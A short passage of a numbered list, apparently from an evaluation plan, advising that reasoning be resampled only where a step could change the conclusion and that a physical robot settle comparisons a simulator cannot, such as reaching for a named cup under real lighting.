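7. Resample the reasoning only in runs where a particular step could change the conclusion.
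8. Use a physical robot for the one or two comparisons that the simulator can't settle, such as whether the arm reaches for the named cup under real lighting.
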